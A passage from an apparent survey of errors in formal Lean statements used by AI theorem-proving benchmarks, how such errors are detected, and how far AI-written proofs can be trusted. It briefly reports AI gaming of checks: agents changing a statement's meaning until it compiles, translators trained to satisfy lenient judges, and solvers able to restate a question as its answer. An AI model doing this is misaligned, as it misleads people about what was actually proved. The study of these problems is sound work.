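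A single item can have several faults. One ProverBench problem is about whole numbers with x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. It sets u = y − 2x and gives the solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. Substituting u turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, whose solutions satisfy u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, so the source has x and u swapped. The Lean version also omits the definition of u and states the formula for every u and n. With x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and n = 0, the formula becomes 0 = 1.

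For PutnamBench, the 28 statements that Logical Intelligence corrected are 4.2% of the 672.

Research mathematics has not been easier to get right. By November 2026 Formal Conjectures had 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 were open problems, 2,923 were solved ones and the rest were supporting facts, such as tests of definitions. Firsching and colleagues counted 291 corrected errors and sorted them by cause:

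| Cause | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the source | 140 | Leaving out a hypothesis that the source gives |
| Overlooking how Lean treats a type or operation | 103 | Forgetting that 0 is a natural number |
| Unstated conventions in the source | 23 | A question meant only for sufficiently large N |
| Errors that crept in as others repeated the problem | 15 | "Exactly" where the original had "at most" |
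| Misreading Lean's syntax | 9 | A bracket in the wrong place |
| A mathematical mistake in the source | 1 | A missing bound that makes the question trivial |

The 252 errors in the first, second and fifth rows, 87% of the total, arose in translation from sound sources. Browning and colleagues report different totals for the same collection, 3,604 statements and 511 merged corrections in early October, so the two teams must be counting different things. Neither team's total gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many faults remain.

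Two audits of smaller sets come closer to giving an error rate. Firsching and colleagues checked a fixed sample of 100 statements, drawn from everything in the collection except the open problems, and found 14 unfaithful. Lean experts wrote the *Annals* statements by hand over ten months and reviewed each one in depth, yet the later AI audit found mistakes in the statements for 11 of the 50 papers. Browning and colleagues fixed these mistakes before release, and nobody has reported another since.

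### Erdős problems with the wrong wording

Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which a public website now collects. They account for 3,424 of the statements in Formal Conjectures, and AI systems regularly try to solve them. Several attempts have produced a proof that resolved the problem as worded but not the problem Erdős intended.

Erdős Problem 728 asks for natural numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, with a and b both larger than εn and a + b larger than n + C log n, for given positive constants ε and C. As worded in the source, the problem has the trivial solution n = 1, a = k and b = k + 1 for any large enough k. The divisibility holds because (2k)! divided by k!·(k + 1)! is a Catalan number, which is always an integer. For example, 3!·4! = 144 divides 6! = 720. The other conditions only require k > ε and 2k + 1 > 1, since log 1 = 0. Erdős evidently wanted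 a + b to be only slightly larger than n. The corrected statement therefore also requires a + b to be less than n + C′ log n, where C′ is any constant larger than C, which excludes n = 1.

Problem 918 asks for a graph with ℵ₂ vertices that needs ℵ₂ colours, although every part of it with ℵ₁ vertices needs at most ℵ₀. The three smallest infinite sizes are ℵ₀ (the size of the natural numbers), ℵ₁ and ℵ₂. A later paper by Erdős left out "at most", and a draft Lean version followed it, so every part with ℵ₁ vertices had to need exactly ℵ₀ colours. DeepMind's prover AlphaProof then found a trivial solution, because no graph can meet this condition. If ℵ₀ colours are enough for ℵ₁ vertices, some colour must occur on ℵ₁ of them. No edges join those vertices, so they form a part with ℵ₁ vertices that needs only one colour.

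Problem 124 attracted more attention because Aristotle proved it without human help and the result looked like an early success for AI on an open problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes it as a proof of a weaker version than Erdős intended. Firsching and colleagues write that the Lean statement had an unintended hypothesis, but that the proof never used it. Both accounts can be right if the statement was still weaker than Erdős intended without that hypothesis. The proof was valid, and the disagreement is only about which problem it solved.

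A formal statement written before the proof also cannot have been worded to suit that proof. When OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, its Lean proof used the statement already in Formal Conjectures, with only technical adjustments.

### What faulty items do to a score

False statements lower the highest possible score on a benchmark. If u of N statements are unprovable, the maximum is (N − u)/N. The audited sample of 100 statements from Formal Conjectures has 4 that are unprovable, so no system can score more than 96% on it. In miniF2F, 16 of the 488 statements are unprovable, so the maximum is 96.7%.

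A false item lowers a system's score only if the system could have proved the corrected version. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* corrected 20 unprovable statements and ran two small provers on them. Both had scored 0 on the originals, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 3 of the corrected versions and Kimina-Prover-8B proved 2. If 4% of a benchmark's items are false, a system that could prove 15% of the corrected versions scores 0.6 percentage points too low, and one that could prove all of them scores 4 points too low.

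Formal statements that are much easier than the intended problems raise benchmark scores. Ospanov and colleagues had one model translate miniF2F's English problems into Lean and another try to prove the translations. The best pair of models produced accepted proofs for 77.5% of the 244 test problems. Excluding proofs of heavily simplified problems lowered the score to 49.2%, a difference of 69 problems. On a version of the benchmark with corrected statements, the same exclusion lowered the score from 74.2% to 69.7%, a difference of only 11 problems, so most of the inflation came from the wording of the original benchmark.

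The two effects can hide each other. Suppose that N = 100, with 4 unprovable items and 3 weak ones that every system can prove, and that a system can prove a share a of the remaining 93. Its score is then

(93a + 3) / 100.

| Share of sound items the system can prove | Reported score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.6% |
| 43% | 43.0% |
| 60% | 58.8% |
| 90% | 86.7% |
| 100% | 96.0% |

The faults leave a system at 43% with the right score by coincidence, but they make weaker systems look slightly better than they are and stronger ones look worse. This shrinks the differences between systems but doesn't change their order, as long as every system proves the same weak items.

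These numbers match the audited sample. Of its 14 unfaithful statements, 4 are unprovable, 3 are weaker than intended, and 7 are at least as hard as the originals. Claude Opus 5 proved the most statements, 68. Excluding the unprovable and weaker statements leaves 93. Claude Opus 5 proved 65 of those (70%) if it proved all three weaker statements, and 68 (73%) if it proved none of them. Firsching and colleagues conclude that the faults had little effect on their results, and these percentages support that conclusion for this sample.

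Errors in the formal statements matter more as scores approach 100%, because a few false statements can account for every problem a system has left to solve. If four systems have proved all 100 ProofBench problems, none of the formal statements can be false, but the perfect scores don't show how many are weaker than the intended theorems.

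## How errors in formal statements are found

No program can prove that Lean code matches a sentence of ordinary prose, so every method for finding faulty statements is indirect. A person or an AI model can compare the two versions side by side. They can also use Lean to test the formal statement. For example, if the intended theorem is true, a proof of the formal statement's negation reveals an error, while a proof that the formal statement is equivalent to a trusted version is evidence that it is correct.

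### Expert review

An expert who compares a formal statement with its source can in principle catch any kind of fault. Measuring how often experts succeed requires statements with known faults.

*Hard proof-based auto-formalization benchmark* (Rute, 2025) proposed a benchmark in which systems would formalise and prove theorems from research papers. Rute thought that about a quarter of the statements in some existing benchmarks were wrong, and he wanted people to check each new statement three times. To test the review process, Kim Morrison contributed a statement with a deliberate elementary error in April 2025.

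The statement is about Jeffrey Lagarias's theorem that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality for σ(n), the sum of the divisors of n. The solver may assume two older results by Guy Robin. One is that if the Riemann hypothesis is false, σ(n) exceeds a certain bound for infinitely many n. Lean users usually write this as "for every n, there is a larger n′ for which σ(n′) exceeds the bound". Morrison's line introduces n′ but then states the inequality for n, so it requires σ(n) to exceed the bound for every n. That fails at n = 17, where σ(17) is 18 and the bound is above 31. The assumption is therefore that if the Riemann hypothesis is false, a false statement is true. This amounts to assuming the Riemann hypothesis, which makes one direction of Lagarias's equivalence immediate.

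Nobody in the thread pointed this out, and Morrison did not confirm there whether it was the planted error. One planted error is too few to measure how reliably reviewers find errors, but a benchmark's organisers could plant 20 and count how many the reviewers find.

Experts also disagree with one another. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had three reviewers independently grade 59 machine translations of textbook theorems. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of them. On 69 translations that an AI judge had rejected, which are probably harder to assess, pairs agreed on only 70% to 75%.

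Two teams have also rechecked ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 Lean translations labeled by hand as right or wrong in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss et al., 2024). *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi et al., 2026) reviewed 471 translations labeled right and relabeled 102 as wrong. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu et al., 2026) disputed 340 of 1,127 labels, though it used a strict standard under which a theorem about natural numbers does not match one about integers. Most accuracy figures for automatic methods measure agreement with labels like these, so some of the measured error comes from mistakes in the human labels.

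### Proving what should not be provable

If a formal statement is false, its negation has a proof. Proving the negation of a statement about all n usually means finding one n for which the statement fails and proving that it does. Software can write the negation automatically and pass it to a prover. It can also keep the hypotheses, replace the conclusion with `False` and run the prover on the result. A proof would show that the original statement is vacuous. Both checks are necessary because a vacuous statement is true and so can't be disproved, while a false statement has hypotheses that can all hold at once, so `False` can't be derived from them.

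Neither attempt will reveal a true statement that is weaker than the intended theorem, but a suspiciously easy proof sometimes will. In the same thread as Morrison's test, Bolton Bailey contributed a theorem from one of their own papers, that for some constant k a certain distance is at least k times a given expression. Thomas Zhu pointed out a one-line proof that takes k = 0. The paper, like the formal statement, had left out the condition that k must be positive. Bailey noted that even a complete Lean proof would not have exposed the mistake, since it would have used the correct value of k and nobody would have noticed that k = 0 also works.

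These methods almost never raise false alarms, since the kernel checks every disproof. But a disproof does not show whether the mistake was in the textbook or in the formalization. Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of their 227 textbook statements as defective, some because the textbook's own version was false. When a prover finds no disproof, the statement may still be false, because the prover may have missed the counterexample.

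### Testing new definitions

A wrong definition often goes unnoticed until somebody tries to prove a simple fact about it. Only finite groups could satisfy the faulty definition of polynomial growth in Formal Conjectures, so trying to prove that the integers have polynomial growth would have exposed the error. Good tests include an example that should satisfy the definition, to catch definitions that are too strict, and one that should not, to catch those that are too loose.

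Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, used tests of this kind when building LCS-Bench, a roughly 85,000-line Lean version of a logic textbook. Before agents relied on a definition, the software searched for objects that satisfied it but should not have. One error still got through, in the rule for proving that everything has a property. The rule allows this conclusion if one can prove the property for an arbitrary y and no assumption mentions y. The agent left out the condition about assumptions, which the textbook gives at the end of a long definition. Without it, one could assume that y is even and conclude that every number is even.

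Lean accepted the faulty rule because a set of logical rules can be well defined and still allow bad inferences. The agent then repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem about the rules, and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert traced the failure to the missing condition. Experts spent about six person-months on the project and rewrote roughly 30% of its major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems.

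The same idea works for whole statements. ShadowBench, by Chen and colleagues, splits a trusted statement into several smaller ones that together mean the same thing. A translation passes if it implies each of the smaller statements and they jointly imply it. If it fails, the smaller statements it doesn't imply suggest what is missing. Tests of definitions have no general accuracy rate, since they catch only the faults that someone thought to test for.

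### Equivalence with a reference statement

When a benchmark already has a trusted Lean version of a theorem, software can compare a new translation with it. BEq+, the test used for FormalTCS, is based on bidirectional extended definitional equivalence (BEq). *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) defines two formal statements as equivalent if and only if each can be formally proved from the other using tactics that preserve meaning.

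BEq+ looks for these proofs with a fixed procedure that needs no language model. To derive statement T from statement S, it tries three approaches in order:

1. It searches for a one-step proof of T and accepts the proof only if it uses S.
2. It matches the conclusion of S with the conclusion of T, then tries to prove the assumptions of S from those of T.
3. It adds the conclusion of S as an intermediate fact and tries to finish with standard tactics.

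BEq+ then does the same with S and T exchanged, and certifies the pair if both directions succeed. On ProofNetVerif, 98.0% of the pairs it certified were correct translations according to the human labels, but it certified only 48.3% of the correct translations.

A failed BEq test is weak evidence that two statements differ, because suitable proofs may exist even if the program doesn't find them in the few ways it tries. The experiments in *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) used a version of BEq in which a language model writes the proofs. Changing how the model sampled its answers raised the number of certified miniF2F pairs from 53 to 58, although the statements were the same. Zhang and colleagues ran a BEq test on pairs of translations that their AI judges had accepted as faithful to the same theorem. It certified all 46 pairs with essentially the same wording but only 67 of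 the 137 pairs with different wording.

The problem gets worse as translators improve. Suppose that 90 of 100 translations are correct and BEq+ certifies 48.3% of those. It then rejects about 47 correct translations along with the 10 wrong ones, so more than four in five of its rejections are mistakes. Poiroux and colleagues found that BEq+ still ranks systems in much the same order as human graders do, so it is useful for comparing weak systems, but it badly understates how many translations are right.

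BEq+ can also certify two statements as equivalent when they mean different things, because a prover can derive any provable statement from any other by ignoring the assumption. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, also counts as a proof that the theorem follows from 1 + 1 = 2. Yu, Wu and colleagues wrote 50 pairs of unrelated provable statements, and BEq+ certified 94% to 96% of them as equivalent, depending on the prover. A stronger prover makes this kind of test less reliable. On 2,236 real pairs labelled as different, BEq+ wrongly certified 2 with its usual tactics and 16 when GPT-5.6 Luna searched for proofs.

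Li and colleagues deal with this by restricting what a proof may do. In SemantEq, a proof may rearrange the logic, replace an expression by one that the library proves equal or equivalent, change variables, or weaken the statement, for instance by dropping part of a conclusion. A program reads the finished proof term to check that every step is of one of these kinds and that the proof really uses the other statement. On 1,303 pairs from ProofNetVerif with the corrected labels, the results were:

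| Method | Correct translations certified, of 369 | Wrong translations certified, of 934 |
|---|---|---|
| BEq+ | 228 (61.8%) | 10 |
| SemantEq's own search | 242 (65.6%) | 0 |

The comparison may slightly favour SemantEq. Of the 102 labels that Li and colleagues corrected, 88 came up for review because SemantEq had not certified those pairs, although a person made each final decision. With the original labels, SemantEq still leads, 51.4% to 48.8%, and again certifies no wrong translation.

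Much longer searches added at most three pairs. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol write the proofs and then checking them against the rules helped more, raising the share of certified pairs from 65.4% to 81.1% on a slightly larger set of 407. The check was needed because, under two of the four prompts, the model produced proofs that compiled in both directions for about 40% of 104 pairs that do not match. The check rejected all of these.

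ACE, a program by Yu, Wu and colleagues, can prove that two statements differ as well as that they are equivalent, and it reports "inconclusive" when it can prove neither. It counts two statements as equivalent only if their assumptions match and their conclusions match. This keeps it from certifying unrelated theorems as equivalent, but it also excludes harmless rewordings, such as replacing "P implies Q" with "not Q implies not P". Of 787 pairs that the team's own review judged faithful, ACE certified 57% to 59% as equivalent and about 32% as different. A proof of difference from ACE shows that two statements are organised differently, which often does not matter.

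LCS-Bench has to compare definitions as well as theorem statements, because agents write both. Its checker accepts two definitions or two theorem statements as equivalent if Lean can reduce them to the same expression or if an automatic tactic, `grind`, proves them equal. For example, it accepts 2·n in place of n + n. Types defined by a list of constructors match only if the constructors have the same names and types, so the benchmark gives agents the names in advance. Feng and colleagues call the checker conservative and incomplete, and they don't report how often it rejects correct work. The best models scored 20.3% on single textbook items. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working as an agent, produced code that compiled for 98.5% of the items but passed the checker on only 18.0%. The difference includes both real errors and correct answers in an unexpected form.

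All these comparisons depend on the reference. A translation that repeats a mistake in the reference passes, and one that avoids it may fail.

### Translation back into prose

A model given only the Lean code can translate it into ordinary language, and a reader can then compare the translation with the original theorem. The reader doesn't need to know Lean, and the comparison works well for finding missing hypotheses and missing parts of a conclusion. It is less effective for faults that the notation hides. For example, when `a` and `b` are natural numbers and `b` is larger than `a`, Lean gives `a - b` the default value 0, but the translation may just say "a minus b".

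*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared direct reading with translation back into English on three large projects by AI agents. For direct reading, DeepSeek-V4-Pro received the Lean statement and the original text. For back-translation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro translated the Lean into English, and a model from a different company compared the translation with the original text.

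| Project | Judged different by direct reading | Judged different after translation back | Same verdict from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath, numerical analysis | 42% | 40% | 72.6% |
| M2F, mostly analysis | 25% | 26% | 74.7% |
| RepoProver, algebraic combinatorics | 18% | 19% | 78.4% |

The two methods often disagreed about which statements were wrong, even though their totals were similar. On RepoProver, two judges that rejected 18% and 19% of statements at random would agree about 70% of the time, so the methods' 78.4% agreement is modest. The totals may be roughly right, but neither method alone is reliable enough to identify which statements need repair.

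Meek and colleagues' main conclusion is that a finished proof is weak evidence that its statement is right. By their count, their own project, OpenMath, had no `sorry` and no extra axioms left, yet the direct judge found that 40 of the 95 statements it assessed differed from the textbook. The most common fault was covering only part of a definition or theorem. In another case, the textbook's result applied to matrices of any size n, but the agent proved seven separate theorems for n = 1 to 7.

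Two of the researchers checked 20 of the judge's verdicts. They agreed with all ten acceptances and eight of the ten rejections. If eight in ten of all 40 rejections are correct, about a third of the statements are wrong, but ten cases give only a rough estimate. Both mistaken rejections came from misunderstanding Mathlib's conventions. For instance, the textbook calls a matrix stable if some constant bounds all its powers. The Lean definition takes the bound as an input, and a matrix is stable if a suitable input exists, but the judge read this input as an extra assumption. The figure for M2F is harder to interpret because nearly all its statements were compared with M2F's own descriptions rather than the textbook.

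### AI judges and critic models

Zhang and colleagues tested a stricter use of AI judges, in which a translation counts as faithful if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro give it at least 9 out of 10. Three people had graded 59 of the translations, and this rule agreed with the majority of them on 54 (91.5%). LeanScorer, an earlier method that scores each part of a statement and combines the scores, agreed on 45.

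The rule's acceptances are more reliable than its rejections. People confirmed 44 of the 46 acceptances but only 10 of the 13 rejections. In a larger set of 67 rejected translations, all by the researchers' own agent, people confirmed 54 of the rejections. The rule mistakenly rejected a translation of the theorem that a contractible space, one that can shrink continuously to a point, is connected and has trivial homotopy groups. Every reviewer who graded the translation accepted it, but Gemini gave it a score of 5.

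How far to trust a rejection depends on how good the translator is. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the judge misses, and f the share of correct ones that it rejects. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

If a judge misses 10% of wrong translations and rejects 10% of faithful ones, 79% of the translations it rejects are actually wrong when the translator gets 30% wrong, but only 8% are when the translator gets 1% wrong. The newest models seem to be close to the second case. GPT-5.2, as the only judge, graded translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 and rejected 54 that compiled. Two other AI systems, one of which was Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed those 54 and found only 4 real errors. The true number may be slightly higher, because that review had missed about one error in six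 in an earlier test. Lean also proved nine pairs of translations equivalent where GPT-5.2 had graded one as faithful and the other as not. This shows that GPT-5.2 was inconsistent, without relying on a reviewer.

Judges such as LeanScorer, which add up scores for the parts of a statement, can miss a small change. Yu, Wu and colleagues slightly altered 50 statements, for example by requiring a group to be commutative, and LeanScorer accepted 42% of the altered statements as faithful to the originals.

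Critic models are language models trained to judge whether a Lean statement correctly translates the original theorem. CriticLean, a 2025 project, trained one by reinforcement learning, and its test set, CriticLeanBench, measures how well a critic separates correct translations from incorrect ones. Developers use critics to filter a translator's output or to reward the translator during training. Li and colleagues warn that a translator trained against a judge that accepts unfaithful statements will learn to produce them. Rute saw the same problem with weak proof checkers.

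Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that reviewers should first check the translations that took an agent the most steps. Giving their agent access to Lean's error messages raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points, but the judges rejected nearly half of those additional translations. The agent had repaired the code until it compiled, sometimes changing its meaning. Among agents with this access, the judges accepted 83% of the translations finished in one or two steps and 12% of those that took 19 to 24 steps.

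### FormalMATH's combined filter

*FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) combined most of these methods to build a set of 5,560 problems. Several models translated each problem many times, and 92.4% of the candidates compiled. General-purpose models, including o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then translated each of these back into English and compared it with the original problem. Only candidates that every model approved remained, which left 32.7% of the original number. A prover then tried to prove the negation of each remaining statement, and removing the statements it disproved reduced the share to 30.1%. Finally, 12 people with International Mathematical Olympiad medals or equivalent ability checked the rest, which left 21.7% of the original number.

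The paper's best-known figure, 72.09%, is the ratio of the last two numbers. The stage-by-stage figures show that it is the share of statements the experts kept, although the abstract describes it as the share retained "before manual verification". The experts rejected more than a quarter of the statements that had passed every automatic check. The work took 22 days and cost $6.89 per statement.

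The finished set still contained errors. Yu announced the set, described in *FormalMATH Benchmarking Formal Mathematical Reasoning of LLM* (2025), on the Lean community's chat in May 2025. Within hours, Rute found a false statement in about the fourth problem he looked at. The statement didn't account for how Lean subtracts natural numbers, and it was false for x = 2. A prover should easily find such a small counterexample, but both the disproof filter and the experts had missed it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* later proved 141 defects in the set.

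Joseph Myers asked how much Lean experience the 12 experts had, whether their instructions listed common traps such as subtraction, and how many people had checked each problem. The thread contains no reply. Myers also wanted to know how often different reviewers had found the same error, because that overlap can be used to estimate how many errors they all missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors in a set and a second finds 20, including 12 that the first also found. The second reviewer therefore found 40% of the first one's errors. If the second reviewer found the same share of all the errors, the set has about 20/0.4 = 50. Together the two found 38, so about 12 remain. The true number is probably higher, since an error that is hard for one reviewer to find tends to be hard for the other.

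### One faulty statement under every check

One of the 227 theorems that Zhang and colleagues used is that a nonempty set G of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Their agent's translation was roughly this:

```lean
theorem one_mem {n : ℕ}
    (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ))
    (hne : G.Nonempty)
    (hmul : ∀ A B, A ∈ G → B ∈ G → A * B ∈ G)
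    (hinv : ∀ A, A ∈ G → A⁻¹ ∈ G) :
    1 ∈ G := by sorry
```

The Lean statement is false, although it looks like a word-for-word translation. Mathlib gives every matrix without an inverse the default inverse 0, so the set that contains only the zero matrix meets all three hypotheses, but for n ≥ 1 it does not contain the identity. The textbook assumes without saying so that every matrix in G is invertible, and the Lean version needs this as a hypothesis. The grades in the table are from the study, and the other results follow from the statement itself.

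| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compiling | Misses the fault |
| Expert review | Catches it by majority: the three reviewers gave 10, 5 and 2 out of 10 |
| Proving the negation | Catches it, if the prover tries G = {0} with n = 1 |
| Deriving a contradiction from the hypotheses | Misses it, because G = {1} meets all of them |
| Testing new definitions | Does not apply, because the statement has no new definitions |
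| Equivalence with a correct reference | Gives no certificate, but cannot tell the fault from an unusual wording |
| Translation back into prose | Probably misses it, because `A⁻¹` becomes "the inverse of A" |
| AI judges | GPT-5.2 gave 6 and Gemini 10, so the rule that requires both to give at least 9 rejects it |

Only the disproof both proves that the formal statement is wrong and shows why. This is possible because the error makes the statement false. If the agent had instead added an unnecessary hypothesis, such as that G is finite, the theorem would be true but weaker than intended, and no disproof would exist. A human or AI reader would have to find that error, and translating the statement back into English would help because the word "finite" would appear in the translation.

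### Repair after release

Maintainers can correct a faulty statement in a published benchmark, but existing scores refer to the old one. Whether those scores still hold depends on the kind of fault. If the old statement was false, only a new run can show which systems can prove the corrected version. If it was too weak, an old proof may no longer count. If it was stronger than intended, a few extra lines of Lean can derive the corrected statement from the old one. Maintainers who keep the submitted proofs can test this without running the systems again.

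Without such checks, a correction leaves old scores uncertain by up to the share of statements that changed, which was 4.2% for PutnamBench.

Correcting a translation benchmark can invalidate old scores, depending on how they were computed. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 formal statements in ProofNet's Lean 4 versions, nearly a third, and published a corrected set as ProofNet#. They left the informal exercises almost unchanged, so scores from human graders, who compare a translation with the informal exercise, remained valid. Scores from tests like BEq+ became invalid because these tests compare a translation with the reference Lean statement, which had changed. Correcting labels can also change scores. When Li and colleagues revised the labels in ProofNetVerif, the share of correct translations that BEq+ certified rose from 48.8% to 61.8%, although the method was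 the same.

A new name or version number lets readers see which statements a score refers to, but only if papers report it, and papers that use miniF2F often don't. Zhang and colleagues left their 18 defective statements in place, marked them, and repeated the main measurements without them. Li and colleagues likewise give their results under both the old and the new labels. Readers can then compare a new system with older ones on the original set and still see how much the faults affect the results.

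## Proofs whose statement or definitions the agent wrote

Comparator compares a submission with a challenge file that someone else wrote and reviewed, but sometimes no complete challenge file exists. A benchmark problem may ask for an answer or an object, so the solver must write a definition as well as a proof. When an AI company releases a new result with its own Lean code, its agents may have written the main statement and every definition it depends on. The kernel can still check these proofs, but the agent has chosen part of what they prove.

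### Definition holes

Comparator's README on Reservoir gives an example of a definition hole, a definition that the solver has to supply. The solver must define a natural number called `large` and prove that 37 is less than it, and can answer with 38. Comparator checks that the definition has the required name and type, and that the definition and the proof use only permitted axioms and pass the kernel. It cannot compare the definition's content with the challenge file, which has only `sorry` in that place.

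Any number above 37 is a good answer, so these checks are enough for that example, but not for the README's other example, which asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The solver must supply a proposition called `ChallengeSolution` and prove that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The author wants `True` or `False`, but a solver can define `ChallengeSolution` as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step, because every proposition is equivalent to itself.

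No extra condition in the challenge file can stop a solver from restating the question as its answer. The axiom `propext` makes a proposition equal to whichever of `True` and `False` is the right answer, so the proposition itself meets any condition that the right answer meets. Asking for a Boolean value instead of a proposition fails too, because `Classical.choice` lets the solver define "true if the Riemann hypothesis holds, and false otherwise" without knowing which it is. A restated question differs from an answer only in its wording, which a condition in Lean can't test. A simple program can check for the words `True` and `False`, but when the answer is a set or a formula, a person usually has to decide whether it is informative. The README tells users to add a further verifier, human or not, for every definition hole.

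Letting the solver write a definition is sometimes harmless. The lean-eval problem about a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere has two holes for the solver to fill. In the first, the solver supplies an atlas, a collection of maps from pieces of the sphere to three-dimensional complex space. In the second, the solver proves that the changes between overlapping maps are complex-analytic. The question is only whether such an atlas exists, so any atlas that satisfies the second part is enough, and nobody has to check that it is the intended one.

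### The Jacobian problem

Another lean-eval problem asks for a particular object, the Jacobian of a curve. A curve here is a smooth one-dimensional shape defined by polynomial equations over some field k, such as the rational numbers. Its Jacobian is a larger shape whose points one can add together, and the dimension of the Jacobian is a whole number called the curve's genus. The item leaves four definitions open: the genus, the Jacobian, the addition on the Jacobian, and a map from the curve to the Jacobian for each point P of the curve with coordinates in k. The solver also has to prove five statements about them:

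- The Jacobian is smooth, and its dimension is the genus.
- It is proper, the algebraic counterpart of compact.
- It is geometrically irreducible, which roughly means that it is in one piece.
- The map from the curve sends P to zero.
- Any map from the curve to another group of this kind that sends P to zero factors through the Jacobian in exactly one way.

Without the last statement, the solver could satisfy the others for every curve by setting the genus to 0 and taking a single point as the Jacobian. A point is a group with one element, it is smooth, proper and irreducible, and the only map from the curve to it sends P to zero.

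The last statement, called a universal property, rules this out. Suppose two solvers supply Jacobians J and J′, with maps a from the curve to J and a′ from the curve to J′. By the universal property of J, there is a map g from J to J′ with a′ = g∘a. By the universal property of J′, there is a map h from J′ to J with a = h∘a′. Then a = (h∘g)∘a. The identity map on J also satisfies this equation, and the universal property allows only one such map, so h∘g is the identity. The same argument shows that g∘h is the identity on J′. J and J′ are therefore the same object up to relabelling, and since the genus has to equal their dimension, both solvers must also give the same genus.

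However, the last two statements both start from a point P with coordinates in k, and some curves have no such point. For example, 3x³ + 4y³ + 5z³ = 0 defines a curve of genus 1 with no rational points, so both statements are vacuous for this curve over the rational numbers. A solver could construct the Jacobian properly for curves with such a point and define it as a single point for all others, skipping the extra step that mathematicians need for those curves, and Comparator would accept the result. Axiom Prover's accepted solution may well treat these curves correctly, but a reader has to check its definition to find out. The item could rule out this shortcut by stating the universal property for differences between two points of the curve, which doesn't require choosing P.

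A list of properties is thus safe if every object that has them is an acceptable answer. This is easy to see for the number above 37 and the atlas on the sphere. For the Jacobian, it takes a short proof, which fails for some of the curves the item covers.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

No one outside OpenAI wrote the theorem statements in its October release. For about 38 of the release's 290 papers with Lean code, the code does not include the main theorem.

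The paper on Lech's conjecture is one of them. The conjecture is about multiplicity, a whole number that measures how singular a shape is at a point. It is 1 where the shape is smooth and 2 where a curve crosses itself once. The conjecture, which comes from a question Christer Lech asked in 1960, is that the multiplicity of a local ring R never exceeds that of a local ring S when S is a flat extension of R. Here R is the algebraic object that describes the shape near the point, and flatness is a technical condition meaning that S varies evenly over R. In the paper, OpenAI claims a proof with no restriction on the dimension, the characteristic or the residue field. The Lean code stops at Corollary 5.4, but Buzzard still calls it an impressive achievement on Xena.

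OpenAI keeps this Lean statement in a folder of Comparator challenges, so a user can run Comparator on it. A pass would show that the code proves Corollary 5.4 exactly as the challenge file states it. It would not make the conjecture more certain, because the challenge file, which Comparator trusts, comes from the same source as the proof, and the check only confirms that the two agree.

Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were finished. He has no reason to believe that the remaining code will fail the tests he recommends, but somebody still has to compare the Lean statement with the paper for the other 252 or so papers with Lean code. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write that many of the formal versions in the release differ from the informal ones in subtle or significant ways, but they give no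 count. The Lean code is still useful. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers, none of which came with Lean code, because of a sign error that Lean code would probably have exposed.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is far longer than anything in OpenAI's release, but it is easier to tell what it proves. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics or Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Teams of Claude agents wrote the rest between 7 and 17 August 2026. The result has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and about 13 million lines, or about 10.5 million without generated boilerplate.

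Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that Comparator matched the final statement with the one already in Mathlib, and that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. Nanoda also accepted the proof. Mathlib's version excludes zeros, so it does not have the fault in Buzzard's two-line example. A reader can find out what the agents proved from a few lines of Mathlib, without reading the other 13 million lines.

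Running the check is harder. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code, but his own machine quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He told the company that he could make no claims until he had seen it compile, and later compiled it on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. Few mathematicians have such a machine, so most people who rely on this proof are trusting someone else's report that it compiles.

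The agents also wrote the thousands of intermediate statements. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. A false statement would have wasted time but would not have endangered the final theorem. The checks did not have to ensure that intermediate theorems match those in the literature. The proof relies on deep results by Mazur, Ribet, and Langlands and Tunnell, but the agents proved only the special cases that the argument needs, so anyone who wants to cite Mazur's theorem from this code has to read the statement first.

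Opinions differ on how useful the intermediate results are. Buzzard told Anthropic that such code is now robust enough to build on, as the proof's many layers show. In October, Avigad, Buzzard and their co-authors wrote that the code probably has little ongoing value, and that Buzzard would continue with his own formalisation of a more modern proof. Both remarks can be true if the first is about agents building on their own work and the second is about people who want a library.

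### How often agents state the right theorem

These cases show that agents can make mistakes when they write their own statements, but not how often they do. In *AIProver*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on 771 theorems without a public Lean version. Each system received a theorem and its proof in ordinary mathematical language and had to write both in Lean. Of the theorems, 700 came from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and 71 from a textbook on bounded arithmetic, a branch of logic.

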